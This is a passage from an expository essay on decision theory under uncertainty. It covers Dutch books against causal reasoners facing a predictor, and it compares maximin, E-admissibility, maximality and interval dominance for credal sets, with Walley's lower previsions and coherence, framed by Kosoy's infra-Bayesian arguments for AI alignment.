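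The same trick works on Bob. When he chooses his side, he thinks he has at least an even chance of winning, so he pays $0.45 for a ticket that returns $1 if he wins. Once he has bet, he thinks his chance is 1/4 and sells the ticket for $0.30. He loses $0.15 whether his answer is right or wrong. The bookie needs to know how Bob reasons but not what the answer is, so this is a Dutch book by the classical standard, unlike Omega's own scheme.

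Appel objected with a case in which the agent slightly prefers the left-hand path. If it took the right-hand one, that would probably be because a cosmic ray had hit it, so taking that path is terrible news, although choosing it would do little harm. To profit from the difference between the news and the harm, a bookie has to get the agent to take the right-hand path, but a bet large enough to do that makes the path a sensible choice, and taking it is no longer bad news. Demski answered by keeping the bets tiny. The money at stake then shrinks along with the agent's probability of taking the act, so a causal reasoner loses little by differing from an evidential one about acts it will almost never take. This doesn't help Bob, who takes one side or the other every time. Demski concluded that causal and evidential expectations ought to agree, but was unsure how special a status Dutch books should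 have in settling the matter.

### How good does Omega have to be?

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, describes the debate over such cases as an impasse, with most causal theorists distrusting the intuitions behind them. One source of distrust is the predictor. Kosoy's Omega never fails, but the scheme doesn't need that much skill. If Omega foresees Bob's side with probability *q*, he wins with probability

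*q* × 1/4 + (1 − *q*) × 3/4 = 3/4 − *q*/2

and he loses money on average once *q* is above about 0.55. A forecaster who is right three times in four would cost him about $0.21 a round. The seller of the boxes needs even less. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A causal reasoner still sees a gain of at least five cents, and she still makes more than five cents a sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds against human players.

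Neal agrees that modestly accurate prediction is feasible with present technology. Groups of people differ in almost everything, presumably including their choices in Newcomb's problem, so a predictor with good records could beat chance by sorting people into categories. Near-perfect prediction would require accurately simulating the person's thoughts. Neal sides with the causal theorists about the realistic cases and argues that no ordinary method could create Newcomb insurance, a variant with a sequence of decisions.

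Choices in the two-question bet may be harder to predict than choices in Newcomb's problem. A causal reasoner who takes both boxes has no reason to reconsider after guessing the prediction, but Bob wants to switch sides as soon as he guesses what Omega predicted. If he keeps switching, as one reader of *Dutch-Booking CDT* thought a causal reasoner might, his final choice will be hard to predict from statistics about people like him. Neal argues that causal reasoning can sometimes end in a kind of mental coin toss, such as choosing by whether the digits of your phone number add up to an even number.

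This protects a person from a statistician, but not a deterministic program from someone who has its source code. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that anyone with the code can predict the program's choices perfectly, and that it would be strange if such a program could not count as a causal reasoner. If Omega forecasts by simulating Bob's thoughts, and the simulation is conscious, Bob can't tell whether he is the original or the simulation. If he is the simulation, his bet influences which question Omega asks. Neal concludes that in such a world even a causal reasoner should take one box. By the same reasoning, a causal Bob would have to drop act-independence on causal grounds.

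### Learning what betting pays

Bob could avoid this dispute by tracking what betting earns him. Act-independence rules out the hypothesis "I lose every bet I take." Suppose Alice, who does lose every bet, is allowed to consider it and starts with a credence of one in a million. If she looks only one bet ahead, she accepts the $1.10 terms only while her credence in winning is at least 0.476, so her credence in losing is at most 0.524. Each loss therefore multiplies her credence in the hypothesis by at least 1/0.524, or about 1.9. A credence can't exceed 1, so she stops after at most 21 bets.

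Omega could refute this hypothesis by letting her win once. But Alice can use a vaguer one, that her bets win with some fixed but unknown chance whichever side she takes, with every chance equally likely at the start. After *w* wins and *l* losses, Laplace's rule of succession gives her next bet a (*w* + 1)/(*w* + *l* + 2) chance of winning. Putting this into the expected value of 2.1*p* − 1, we find that another bet looks worth taking, or at least breaks even, when

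1.1*w* − *l* ≥ −0.1

The left-hand side is her total winnings so far, in dollars. She stops as soon as she is more than ten cents down, and she can lose at most a dollar on one bet, so she never loses more than $1.10 in total, whatever Omega does. Against the Omega of the two-question bet, she would take about two bets and lose about $0.95 on average. The $1.10 limit holds even though her model of Omega is wrong, so it doesn't depend on realizability.

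Her rule can make her miss out on money even when the bookmaker is honest and picks questions blindly. She has an even chance of losing the first bet, and if she loses it, she never bets again and forgoes five cents a round. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a learner that gives up less easily. Each of its hypotheses recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The learner's own estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner expects, the learner must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from those tests falls further and further below the total promised.

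One way to build such a learner is to hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises. The highest bidder chooses the learner's action, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances, which shrink over time but never stop, let it bid again occasionally.

Oesterheld and colleagues test the idea on a simplified adversarial offer. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the first option, and 0 otherwise. A perfectly informed reasoner runs into a contradiction, because knowing which option it will take makes the other one better. Their learner avoids this problem. The hypothesis "take the sure 1/2" always predicts its reward correctly, so the learner can reject it only finitely many times and must come to expect at least 1/2. Since the learner's estimates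 can't stay above its rewards, it must also earn at least 1/2 on average, which requires taking the sure option almost every time.

On the same scale, a loss for Bob counts as 0, a refusal as 0.476 and a win as 1. A bet against Omega then earns 0.25 on average. A hypothesis that recommends refusing and predicts a reward of 0.476 is always right, so the share of rounds in which the learner bets shrinks towards zero. But if the learner is offered either a sure payment or a ticket that pays the value of some remote binary digit of π, and it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take the ticket whenever the sure payment is below 1/2. It would therefore accept the $1.10 bet on such digits from a bookmaker who couldn't choose them to beat it.

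These guarantees hold only in the long run, while the learner's goal is only to maximize the reward in the present round. The learner also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. In predicted-choice problems it generally ends up making the same choices as evidential reasoners, although it only compares promised rewards with results and never considers what its choice is evidence for.

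Much of Kosoy's claim therefore depends on how the agent frames its hypotheses. No run of losses can lead a Bayesian to refuse the bets if its hypotheses are all about the answers to questions, but a few losses are enough if they are about what an act pays. The second framing isn't unusual, since Bayesian models of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, already let rewards depend on acts. But it doesn't remove the wider worry about worlds more complicated than any of the agent's hypotheses. Alice is safe here because she can refuse, which has a known value, and many real decisions include no such option.

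### Tossing a coin

If Bob wants to keep betting, he can try to make himself unpredictable. How well this works depends on what Omega knows about his coin when it picks the question:

| How Bob bets | Chance of winning | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a side, and Omega foresees it | 1/4 | −$0.475 |
| Tosses a fair coin that Omega can't foresee | 1/2 | +$0.05 |
| Tosses a fair coin that Omega does foresee | 1/4 | −$0.475 |

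The hidden coin doesn't have to be perfectly fair. If its likelier side comes up with probability *h*, and Omega knows *h* but can't foresee the toss, Bob wins with probability 3/4 − *h*/2. He makes money on average as long as *h* is below about 0.55.

A causal Bob still has no reason to toss the coin, because by his estimate a fair coin is worth exactly halfway between the two sides. If his credence in yes is 0.6, betting yes looks worth $0.26, betting no −$0.16 and tossing the coin $0.05, so tossing seems $0.21 worse than betting yes. At a credence of 0.5 all three tie, and a Bayesian who breaks ties alphabetically follows the rules as well as one who tosses. Kosoy makes the same point, granting that some priors would make the two sides tie but adding that a tie doesn't single out the random policy.

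This reasoning assumes that Bob's way of choosing gives him no evidence about which question he will hear. An evidential Bob puts his chance of winning at 1/4 if he picks a side and 1/2 if he tosses a hidden coin, so he strictly prefers tossing the coin to picking a side or refusing. A causal Bob would agree if he could fix his policy before Omega made its forecast, because the policy would then influence the question. So the first step of Kosoy's argument, that a Bayesian never needs to randomise, also fails when the bets depend on the agent's policy.

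An opponent may also penalise coin tossing. Robert Nozick, who first published Newcomb's problem, stipulated that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if you choose at random. Neal finds this unmotivated and compares it to penalising anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who watches the buyer and empties both boxes if the buyer tosses a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so a causal buyer picks a box without the coin and loses $0.25 on average, as before. In the two-question bet, Omega controls only the question, so it can't impose such a penalty. The most it could do about a hidden coin is stop offering Bob bets.

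Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require an agent to randomise, and their learner can meet its guarantees without doing so. A deterministic program can make only pseudo-random choices, and an Omega with a copy of the program can work those out in advance.

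## Which quasi-Bayesian rules refuse the predictor's bets?

An agent with a credal set can follow any of several decision rules. If the set contains a single probability function, they all amount to maximising expected value. If it contains more than one, the rules can give different results, as they do for Omega's bet. If the agent has no coin to toss, the maximin rule requires it to refuse the bet, two other rules permit it to refuse, and a fourth forbids refusal.

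### Four decision rules

Write *E*ₚ(*f*) for the expected value of an option *f* under a probability function *p* in the credal set. The maximin rule scores each option by its worst case:

choose the option *f* with the highest value of min *E*ₚ(*f*)

The minimum is over every *p* in the set. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preference in 1989. Levi writes in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) that Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had already recommended it in 1982.

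Levi's own rule is E-admissibility, where the E stands for "expectation". It allows an option only if the option is best under at least one function in the set:

allow *f* if, for some *p*, *E*ₚ(*f*) ≥ *E*ₚ(*g*) for every option *g*

The statistician Peter Walley defended a more permissive rule, maximality, in a 1991 book. It rejects an option only if a single rival beats it under every function in the set:

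reject *f* if, for some option *g*, *E*ₚ(*g*) > *E*ₚ(*f*) for every *p*

Maximality requires an option to do at least as well as each rival under some *p*, but the *p* can differ from rival to rival. E-admissibility requires a single *p* under which the option does at least as well as every rival. Maximality permits refusing Omega's bet, but E-admissibility does not.

Interval dominance is weaker still. It compares the worst case of one option with the best case of another:

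reject *f* if, for some option *g*, min *E*ₚ(*g*) > max *E*ₚ(*f*)

Troffaes cites a 2003 paper by Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini on diagnosing dementia for its discussion of interval dominance. According to *Nonlinear desirability theory* (2022), if interval dominance rejects *f*, there is some price at which the agent would be willing both to sell *f* and to buy another option *g*.

Troffaes's coin, whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70, shows how maximality and interval dominance differ. One option pays 4 units on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails. The first has an expected value between 1.12 and 2.80 units, and the second between 0.93 and 2.78. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps both options. But the first option has the higher expected value at every probability in the range, so maximality rejects the second.

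Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option survives maximality, and that every option that survives maximality survives interval dominance. A maximin choice also always survives maximality, but it may not be E-admissible. In the coin example, maximin selects the flat payment of 2.35 units, which isn't best at any probability of heads.

### The verdicts on Omega's bet

Suppose an agent has heard Omega's question and its credence in yes, *p*, could be anything from 0 to 1. It can bet yes, bet no or refuse:

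| Option | Expected value at credence *p* | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet yes | 2.1*p* − 1 | −$1.00 | +$1.10 |
| Bet no | 1.1 − 2.1*p* | −$1.00 | +$1.10 |
| Refuse | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Refusing has the best worst case, so maximin requires it. Interval dominance rules out nothing, because no option's lowest value is above another option's highest value. Maximality also keeps all three options. Refusing beats betting yes if *p* is 0 and beats betting no if *p* is 1, so neither bet is better than refusing throughout the range. But E-admissibility rules out refusing, because it permits an option only if some value of *p* makes that option at least as good as the others, and the better bet is worth at least five cents at every value of *p*.

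| Rule | Betting | Refusing | Average result against Omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Forbidden | Required | $0 |
| E-admissibility | Required | Forbidden | −$0.475 a round |
| Maximality | Allowed | Allowed | −$0.475 or $0, depending on the choice |
| Interval dominance | Allowed | Allowed | −$0.475 or $0, depending on the choice |

An agent that follows E-admissibility is quasi-Bayesian in the broad sense, and it loses as much as Bob if Omega can foresee which side it will take. Maximality and interval dominance don't protect the agent either, because they don't determine whether it bets or refuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Jon Williamson's complaint that credal sets lead to paralysis because they leave too many options incomparable. It replies that one reason to use credal sets is to represent options that really are incomparable. This is a fair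 defence of credal sets as a model of belief, but an agent facing Omega still has to either bet or refuse.

Walley's view allows a further rule, such as maximin, to settle such cases. Levi points out that applying maximin to the options that survive maximality gives the same result as applying it to all the options. An agent that uses maximin in this way refuses Omega's bet.

Levi discusses nearly the same choice without a predictor. One gamble wins $55 if some hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, another wins $55 if it is false and loses $45 if it is true, and the third option pays nothing. The probability of the hypothesis can be anything from 0 to 1. He reaches the same verdicts for maximin, maximality and E-admissibility, and he thinks E-admissibility is right to forbid the third option. He calls his own position "quasi Bayesian" and thinks people who follow maximin or maximality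 have abandoned Bayesianism, so Kosoy's quasi-Bayesians would not be quasi-Bayesian in Levi's sense.

E-admissibility forbids refusal only because the agent can choose which side to bet on. If Omega offered only the yes side, refusing would be best whenever *p* was below 0.476, so Levi's rule would allow it. The agent could likewise refuse the no side if it were offered alone. Levi accepts that whether the agent may refuse depends on the other options, because he thinks choosing from one menu doesn't commit the agent to a ranking that must hold for every other menu. Maximin gives each option a score that doesn't depend on the menu, which Gärdenfors and Sahlin counted as an advantage.

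Whether E-admissibility allows an agent to refuse a bet also depends on the size of the prize. In a second version of Levi's example, the gambles win $45 and lose $55. Doing nothing is now best when the two possibilities are about equally likely, so E-admissibility allows it. It would also allow an agent to refuse Omega's bet if a right answer won only $0.90. Levi objects that maximality treats both versions alike, even though at least one gamble is favourable whatever the probability in the first version but not in the second. This objection is reasonable as a point about using all the available information, but E-admissibility also lets Omega force Levi's agent to bet by making the prize slightly larger than the possible loss.

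E-admissibility is still coherent in the classical sense. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, call a bet favourable if a rule requires the agent to take it when the only alternative is not betting. They prove that no finite set of favourable bets gives a sure loss under maximin, maximality or E-admissibility. If the bets' combined payoff were negative in every state, it would have a negative expected value under any probability *p* in the agent's set. At least one of the bets would then have a negative expected value under *p*, so none of the three rules would require the agent to take it.

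This result doesn't help Levi's agent, because neither side of Omega's bet is favourable in this sense. If Omega offered only one side, the agent could accept or refuse it. The agent has to bet only because Omega lets it choose between the two sides.

### How Ingrid refuses

Ingrid, the agent who turns Omega down in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, follows the maximin rule. Like Bob, she thinks that the answers to A and B are independent and that each is equally likely to be yes or no, but she has no fixed view about how Omega picks the question. Her credal set contains every probability function consistent with her beliefs about the answers, whatever it implies about Omega's choice.

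Suppose Ingrid plans to bet yes on both questions. Under one function in her set, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever at least one answer is no, and she loses $0.475 on average. Every other plan to bet on both questions loses as much under some function in the set. Betting on only one question doesn't help. If she plans to bet yes on A and refuse B, she loses $0.50 on average under the worst function, which has Omega ask A when its answer is no and B otherwise. Refusing both questions is worth zero under every function, so she refuses both.

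She would reach the same decision if she waited to hear the question. Suppose Omega asks A. Her set includes a function under which Omega asks A only when the answer is no, and another under which it asks A only when the answer is yes. Her credence in yes was exactly 0.5 before she heard the question, but after she conditions on hearing A, it ranges from 0 to 1. The tables above show this case, in which each bet has a worst-case expected value of −$1.

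Ingrid is protected because she judges each plan by the function in her set that is worst for that plan, so she uses one function to assess betting yes and another to assess betting no. She doesn't have to believe that her bet affects the answer, and act-independence holds under every function in her set. Troffaes compares maximin to a game against nature, in which nature picks a distribution from the set to minimise the agent's expected gain, and Omega plays nature's role in this problem.

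For each plan Ingrid might adopt, her set contains a function that correctly describes how Omega would respond. No single function is correct for all plans, because Omega responds differently to different plans. Bob has only one function, so he must be wrong about some plans.

### How wide the credal set has to be

Ingrid's set includes every possible credence about how Omega picks the question, but an agent with a narrower set might still bet. If the agent's credence in yes ranges from *a* to *b*, the worst-case expected value is 2.1*a* − 1 for betting yes and 1.1 − 2.1*b* for betting no. Maximin requires the agent to refuse both bets only if both values are negative, which means *a* must be below 0.476 and *b* above 0.524.

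| Credence in yes | Worst case of betting yes | Worst case of betting no | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 | Refuse |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −$0.475 | −$0.475 | Refuse |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | −$0.055 | −$0.055 | Refuse |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | +$0.029 | +$0.029 | Bet on either side |
| 0 to 0.5 | −$1.00 | +$0.05 | Bet no |

The last row shows that a wide set isn't enough to make an agent refuse the bets. If the agent is sure that "yes" is no more likely than "no", it will bet on "no", and Omega can exploit this.

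The range from 0.25 to 0.75 suits an agent that knows Omega's method but not which bet Omega foresaw, as in the sealed-envelope case. The agent's worst case then equals the average loss it would suffer by betting. The worst case of either bet is negative at every prize below $3, so the agent refuses at exactly the prizes where Omega would profit.

A maximin agent can also lose to Omega if its credal set leaves out how Omega actually behaves. If the agent's credence in yes ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and Omega raised the prize to $2.90, betting on either side would have a worst-case expected value of +$0.17. The agent would bet and lose an average of two and a half cents a round.

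### What a hidden coin changes

Gelb lets the bettor only bet yes, bet no or refuse. Suppose Ingrid can also toss a fair coin that Omega can't foresee, and bet yes on heads and no on tails. The values of the two bets always add up to ten cents, so tossing is worth five cents whatever *p* is, and maximin requires her to toss the coin and bet. Refusing is worth five cents less than tossing under every function in her set, so maximality now rules it out. Interval dominance does too, because the lowest value of tossing is above the highest value of refusing.

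| Rule | Options it allows with a hidden fair coin | Can Omega still exploit the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Toss | No |
| E-admissibility | Bet yes, bet no or toss | Yes, if it settles on a side |
| Maximality | Bet yes, bet no or toss | Yes, if it settles on a side |
| Interval dominance | Bet yes, bet no or toss | Yes, if it settles on a side |

Ingrid's refusal therefore depends on her having no hidden coin. If she has one, she accepts Omega's bets and makes a small profit. If Omega can foresee the toss, her credal set should include functions under which the question depends on how the coin will land. Tossing is then no safer than choosing a side, so she refuses. The coin must also be nearly fair for her to accept. If her credence in yes runs from 0 to 1 and the coin's chance of heads is outside the range from 0.476 to 0.524, tossing it has a negative worst case, so she refuses.

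Levi lets agents use a second rule to choose among E-admissible options, and one he considers is to take the option with the best worst-case expected value. With this rule, his agent tosses the coin, as Ingrid does. Without a coin, both bets have a worst-case expected value of −$1, and the agent still has to pick one because refusing is not E-admissible.

The coin removes the disagreement between maximality and E-admissibility in this example. Walley proved that the two rules always agree if the credal set is closed and the agent can mix its options in any proportions. Schervish and colleagues show that the rules can disagree if the set is not closed, even when the agent can mix freely.

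Walley thinks it reasonable to assume that agents can mix their options freely. Levi thinks this ability is unusual, and argues that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options. He has a point, and the assumption is more demanding when the predictor is Omega, because the agent needs a coin or similar device and must also hide the result from an expert predictor.

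### The least favourable prior

Kosoy anticipates the reply that a Bayesian needs only some reason to randomise. For example, if Bob's credence in yes varied unpredictably around 0.5, he would sometimes bet yes and sometimes no, as if tossing a coin. Kosoy answers that quasi-Bayesianism already does something like this, and explains it with an idea from game theory.

Imagine a game in which Ingrid chooses how to bet and an opponent chooses the probability that the answer is yes. Whatever she gains, the opponent loses. Her average results include these:

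| Ingrid's policy | Yes has probability 0 | Yes has probability 0.5 | Yes has probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet yes | −$1.00 | +$0.05 | +$1.10 |
| Always bet no | +$1.10 | +$0.05 | −$1.00 |
| Toss a hidden fair coin | +$0.05 | +$0.05 | +$0.05 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The opponent does best by choosing a probability of 0.5, because at any other probability Ingrid could make more than five cents by betting on the more likely side. So 0.5 is the least favourable prior, the one under which the best policy earns the least.

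If Ingrid tosses the coin and the opponent chooses 0.5, neither can do better by changing only their own choice, so the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. Always betting yes earns Ingrid just as much against 0.5, but it isn't part of an equilibrium, because the opponent could then lower the probability to 0 and take a dollar from her every round.

Bob's credence is 0.5, so he already holds the least favourable prior. Tossing the coin, always betting yes and always betting no are all optimal for him, but Omega can exploit the last two. Kosoy argues that a quasi-Bayesian with a hidden coin follows a policy that is also optimal for a Bayesian, but that the Bayesian could choose a different optimal policy and lose.

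The same thing happens in Troffaes's coin example. An agent that can randomise should no longer take the flat payment of 2.35 units. It can instead give itself a 1/5 chance of taking the option that pays 4 on tails and a 4/5 chance of taking the one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. This mixture is worth 2.40 units on average whether the coin lands heads or tails. The mixture is also optimal for a Bayesian whose credence in heads is 2/5, though that Bayesian would be just as happy to choose either option outright.

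Without randomisation, the option with the best guarantee may not be optimal under any prior. The most Ingrid can guarantee without a coin is zero, by refusing the bets. But under every prior, one of the bets has an expected gain of at least five cents, so no prior makes refusing optimal.

### Should the worst case decide?

Levi thinks this last point counts against maximin. He argues that an agent shouldn't choose an option that isn't best under any probability it takes seriously, just as it shouldn't accept as true something it has ruled out. Under every probability in Ingrid's credal set, one of the two bets has an expected value of at least five cents, though which one depends on the probability. Refusing both bets is therefore not best under any of them.

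If Ingrid has a hidden coin, the objection disappears, since tossing it is optimal at a credence of 0.5. Without a coin, the rule has a real drawback. But knowing that one side is favourable doesn't help her much if she doesn't know which. And the committee agrees only because all its members assume that the answer doesn't depend on her bet. Against Omega, whichever side she picks tends to be wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to bet.

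Kosoy defends maximin by what it guarantees. She treats a credal set as a property the environment might have, rather than as a committee. In Ingrid's case, the property is that the answers to A and B are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, with no restriction on how Omega picks the question. If the environment has this property, Ingrid will earn on average at least the worst-case expected value of her policy, however complicated the rest of the environment is. Kosoy argues that a learning agent can, in the long run, get such a guarantee for every true property it can grasp. E-admissibility gives no such guarantee, because it allows a policy of always betting yes, which is best if yes is certain but loses a dollar a round if no is certain.

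In the infra-Bayesian version of the theory, an agent can plan for the worst case without being absurdly pessimistic. It has a prior over many properties and assumes the worst only about what each property leaves open. For example, some of these properties limit how likely a stroke is, and the agent can learn that they hold, so it doesn't have to plan around having a stroke in the next few seconds.

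Kosoy also argues that maximin is less restrictive than it looks, because the agent can use it to pursue other goals, such as minimising its largest possible regret. Regret here is the gap between what the agent earns on average and what it would have earned by betting on the better side. In the two-question bet, an agent that always bets on the same side could have a regret of up to $2.10 a round. Refusing limits this to $1.10, and tossing a hidden coin limits it to $1.05, so this goal leads to the same choices as maximin here. More generally, Kosoy shows that a target for regret can be rewritten as a maximin guarantee. She acknowledges that such a general framework implies little by itself about how an agent should behave, and sees it as a starting point for asking which properties agents can learn.

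Her defence explains why someone who wants guarantees should follow maximin, but not why an agent should care more about the guaranteed minimum than about possible gains above it. When a reader asked why maximin was the right rule, Kosoy said that a more philosophical defence might be possible, similar to the representation theorems for expected utility, but that she didn't know. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms offer a defence of this kind for single decisions. Under one axiom, an agent that is indifferent between two options never considers a mixture of them worse than either. Ingrid strictly prefers the mixture, because each bet alone has a worst-case expected value of −$1, while tossing a coin between them is worth five cents.

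## Is it incoherent to have no single fair price?

The classical Dutch book argument assumes that an agent has a single fair price for each ticket and would buy or sell at that price. Ingrid has no such price after hearing Omega's question: she would pay nothing for a ticket that returns $1 if the answer is yes, but she would not sell one for less than $1. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, treats the single price as a hidden assumption and notes that bid and ask prices on the stock market need not be equal.

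Cedric Smith dropped the assumption of a single fair price in 1961. Peter Williams developed the idea in a 1975 technical report, which was published only in 2007, and Walley built his 1991 book on it. De Finetti's work inspired all three, but according to *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011), he reacted to Smith's paper mostly with criticism, and Williams recalled that de Finetti found the 1975 report too close to "formal logic".

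### A gap between two prices

De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda (2008) summarise Walley's version in *Exchangeable lower previsions*. For each ticket, the agent has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, which Walley calls the lower and upper previsions. At prices in between, the agent may be undecided, like the earlier agent who would buy the $1 rain ticket for at most $0.30 and sell it for at least $0.70.

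We only need to track buying prices. Someone who sells a rain ticket for $0.70 gains $0.70 if it stays dry and loses $0.30 if it rains, the same as if they had bought a no-rain ticket for $0.30. So the lowest selling price of a $1 ticket is always $1 minus the highest buying price of the opposite ticket.

Write *L*(*X*) for the agent's highest buying price for a ticket *X*. A bookie picks some tickets *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ and sells the agent an amount λᵢ of each, where no λᵢ is negative. The agent's total result is

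λ₁(*X*₁ − *L*(*X*₁)) + … + λₙ(*X*ₙ − *L*(*X*ₙ))

where each *X*ᵢ stands for what the ticket pays in the state that comes about. In the classical set-up the bookie could also choose negative stakes and so make the agent sell at its own buying price. This agent never agreed to that. Its prices avoid sure loss if no choice of tickets and stakes makes the total negative in every state.

### Prices that some probability function fits

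With finitely many states and tickets, an agent's prices avoid sure loss exactly when at least one probability function *p* satisfies

*E*ₚ(*X*) ≥ *L*(*X*) for every ticket *X* that the agent has priced.

Under such a function, each ticket's expected value is at least its buying price and at most its selling price. The set of all such functions is the agent's credal set, so the theorem means that the agent is safe if its credal set is not empty. If every ticket's buying and selling prices are equal, this reduces to the classical theorem for single prices.

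One direction works as it did for single prices. If *p* fits, any package of purchases at the agent's prices has an expected value of zero or more under *p*, so the package can't lose money in every state.

For the other direction, suppose there are two states, rain and dry weather. Plot each bet as a point whose horizontal coordinate is the agent's result if it rains and whose vertical coordinate is its result if it stays dry. Buying the rain ticket at $0.30 is the point (0.70, −0.30), and buying the no-rain ticket at $0.30 is the point (−0.30, 0.70). By choosing the stakes, the bookie can put the agent anywhere in the wedge between the rays from the origin through these two points. The sure losses fill the lower-left quadrant, where both results are negative.

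Now suppose the wedge stays out of the south-west quarter. Both regions are convex, so we can draw a line through the origin with the wedge on one side and the quarter on the other. The line has the equation *ax* + *by* = 0, with the signs of *a* and *b* chosen so that *ax* + *by* is zero or less throughout the quarter. Neither number can then be negative, and we can scale them to add up to 1. If we treat them as the probabilities of rain and dry weather, every bet on the wedge's side of the line has an expected value of zero or more. With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a separating hyperplane.

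In this example, every bet the agent accepts has a non-negative expected value at any probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.7, and these probabilities are the agent's credal set. No probability makes both bets acceptable for the bettor who pays $0.60 for either ticket, because the first ticket requires a probability of rain of at least 0.6 and the second at most 0.4. If the bettor buys both, they lose $0.20 whether or not it rains.

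Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, turn the theorem into a computation. One linear program searches for stakes that guarantee the agent a loss, and its dual searches for a probability function that fits the prices. Exactly one search succeeds, so a computer can run either to check whether a long list of prices exposes the agent to a sure loss.

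### Walley's stronger condition

Avoiding sure loss is a weak requirement. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* notes that it allows an agent's maximum buying price for a ticket to be below the ticket's lowest possible payout. An agent could refuse to pay more than $0.50 for a ticket that pays either $1 or $2, and no bookie could use that refusal to guarantee the agent a loss.

A more plausible case starts from an urn example in *Imprecise probability trees* (De Cooman and Hermans, 2008). The urn contains red, green and blue balls, and the agent will pay up to $0.25 for a $1 ticket on any one colour. Suppose the agent would also pay at most $0.40 for a ticket on "red or green". These prices avoid sure loss, since they fit a probability of 1/3 for each colour. But the agent would pay $0.50 for a red ticket and a green ticket together, and that pair pays exactly what the "red or green" ticket pays.

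Walley's condition, which he calls coherence, excludes such lists. It allows one imaginary sale at the agent's buying price, and requires that no choice of non-negative stakes makes

λ₁(*X*₁ − *L*(*X*₁)) + … + λₙ(*X*ₙ − *L*(*X*ₙ)) − λ₀(*X*₀ − *L*(*X*₀))

negative in every state. If the agent buys red and green at $0.25 each and sells "red or green" at $0.40, the payouts cancel and it is down $0.10 whatever the colour. A bookie made the same three trades with the agent at the races, and that agent really lost its money. This one doesn't, because it never offered to sell "red or green" for $0.40. The calculation shows only that its price is lower than its other prices imply.

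The repair, called natural extension, raises each price to the highest one that the agent's other prices support. This price is the ticket's worst-case expected value over the credal set. In the urn, the agent's prices imply that each colour has a probability of at least 0.25. Blue can then have a probability of at most 0.50, so "red or green" has a probability of at least 0.50.

| $1 ticket | Stated buying price | Corrected buying price | Corrected selling price |
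|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Green | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Blue | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| Red or green | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.75 |

Natural extension also prices tickets that the agent has never considered. For a ticket that pays $3 on red, $1 on green and nothing on blue, the agent should buy at up to $1.00 and sell at $1.75 or more. The method doesn't work if the agent's list of prices allows a sure loss, because then the credal set is empty.

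By the lower envelope theorem, prices meet Walley's condition exactly when they are the worst-case expected values of the tickets under some credal set (a set of probability functions). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* concludes that credal sets have almost the same backing as single credences, from weaker premises. One of those premises, that an agent who accepts two bets should accept their sum, is also used in the classical argument.

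Halpern uses a theorem by Anger and Lembcke to spell out what the condition means for $1 tickets on events. Suppose a package of tickets pays *m* + *n* dollars if an event *U* happens and *m* dollars if it doesn't. The package is worth the same as *m* dollars in cash and *n* tickets on *U*, so the agent's prices for the tickets in it must total no more than *m* + *n* × *L*(*U*). A weaker rule would require only that a ticket on "*A* or *B*" be worth at least as much as separate tickets on *A* and *B* together when the two are incompatible. An agent that pays nothing for any single colour but $0.70 for any pair of colours obeys this weaker rule, yet it would buy all three pairs for $2.10 and collect exactly $2.

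Prices for events can also leave out part of what the agent believes. Halpern compares two bags of 100 marbles. The first contains at most 50 yellow and at most 50 blue marbles, and the second contains as many blue as yellow. Every event has the same lowest and highest probability for both bags. But a ticket that pays $1 on blue and loses $1 on yellow can have any expected value from −$0.50 to +$0.50 for the first bag, and has an expected value of exactly zero for the second. If we know the agent's prices for all tickets, including ones like this, we can recover its closed convex credal set.

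### Must an agent take one side or the other?

Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*, identifies Complementarity as the classical premise that Smith and Walley reject. He starts from Halpern's version of the argument, which places four conditions on an agent's preferences between bets. Complementarity requires that, at any price, the agent finds buying a ticket at least as good as selling it, or the reverse. The other three require the agent to prefer bets that pay at least as much in every state, to have transitive preferences, and to keep its preferences when it combines bets into packages.

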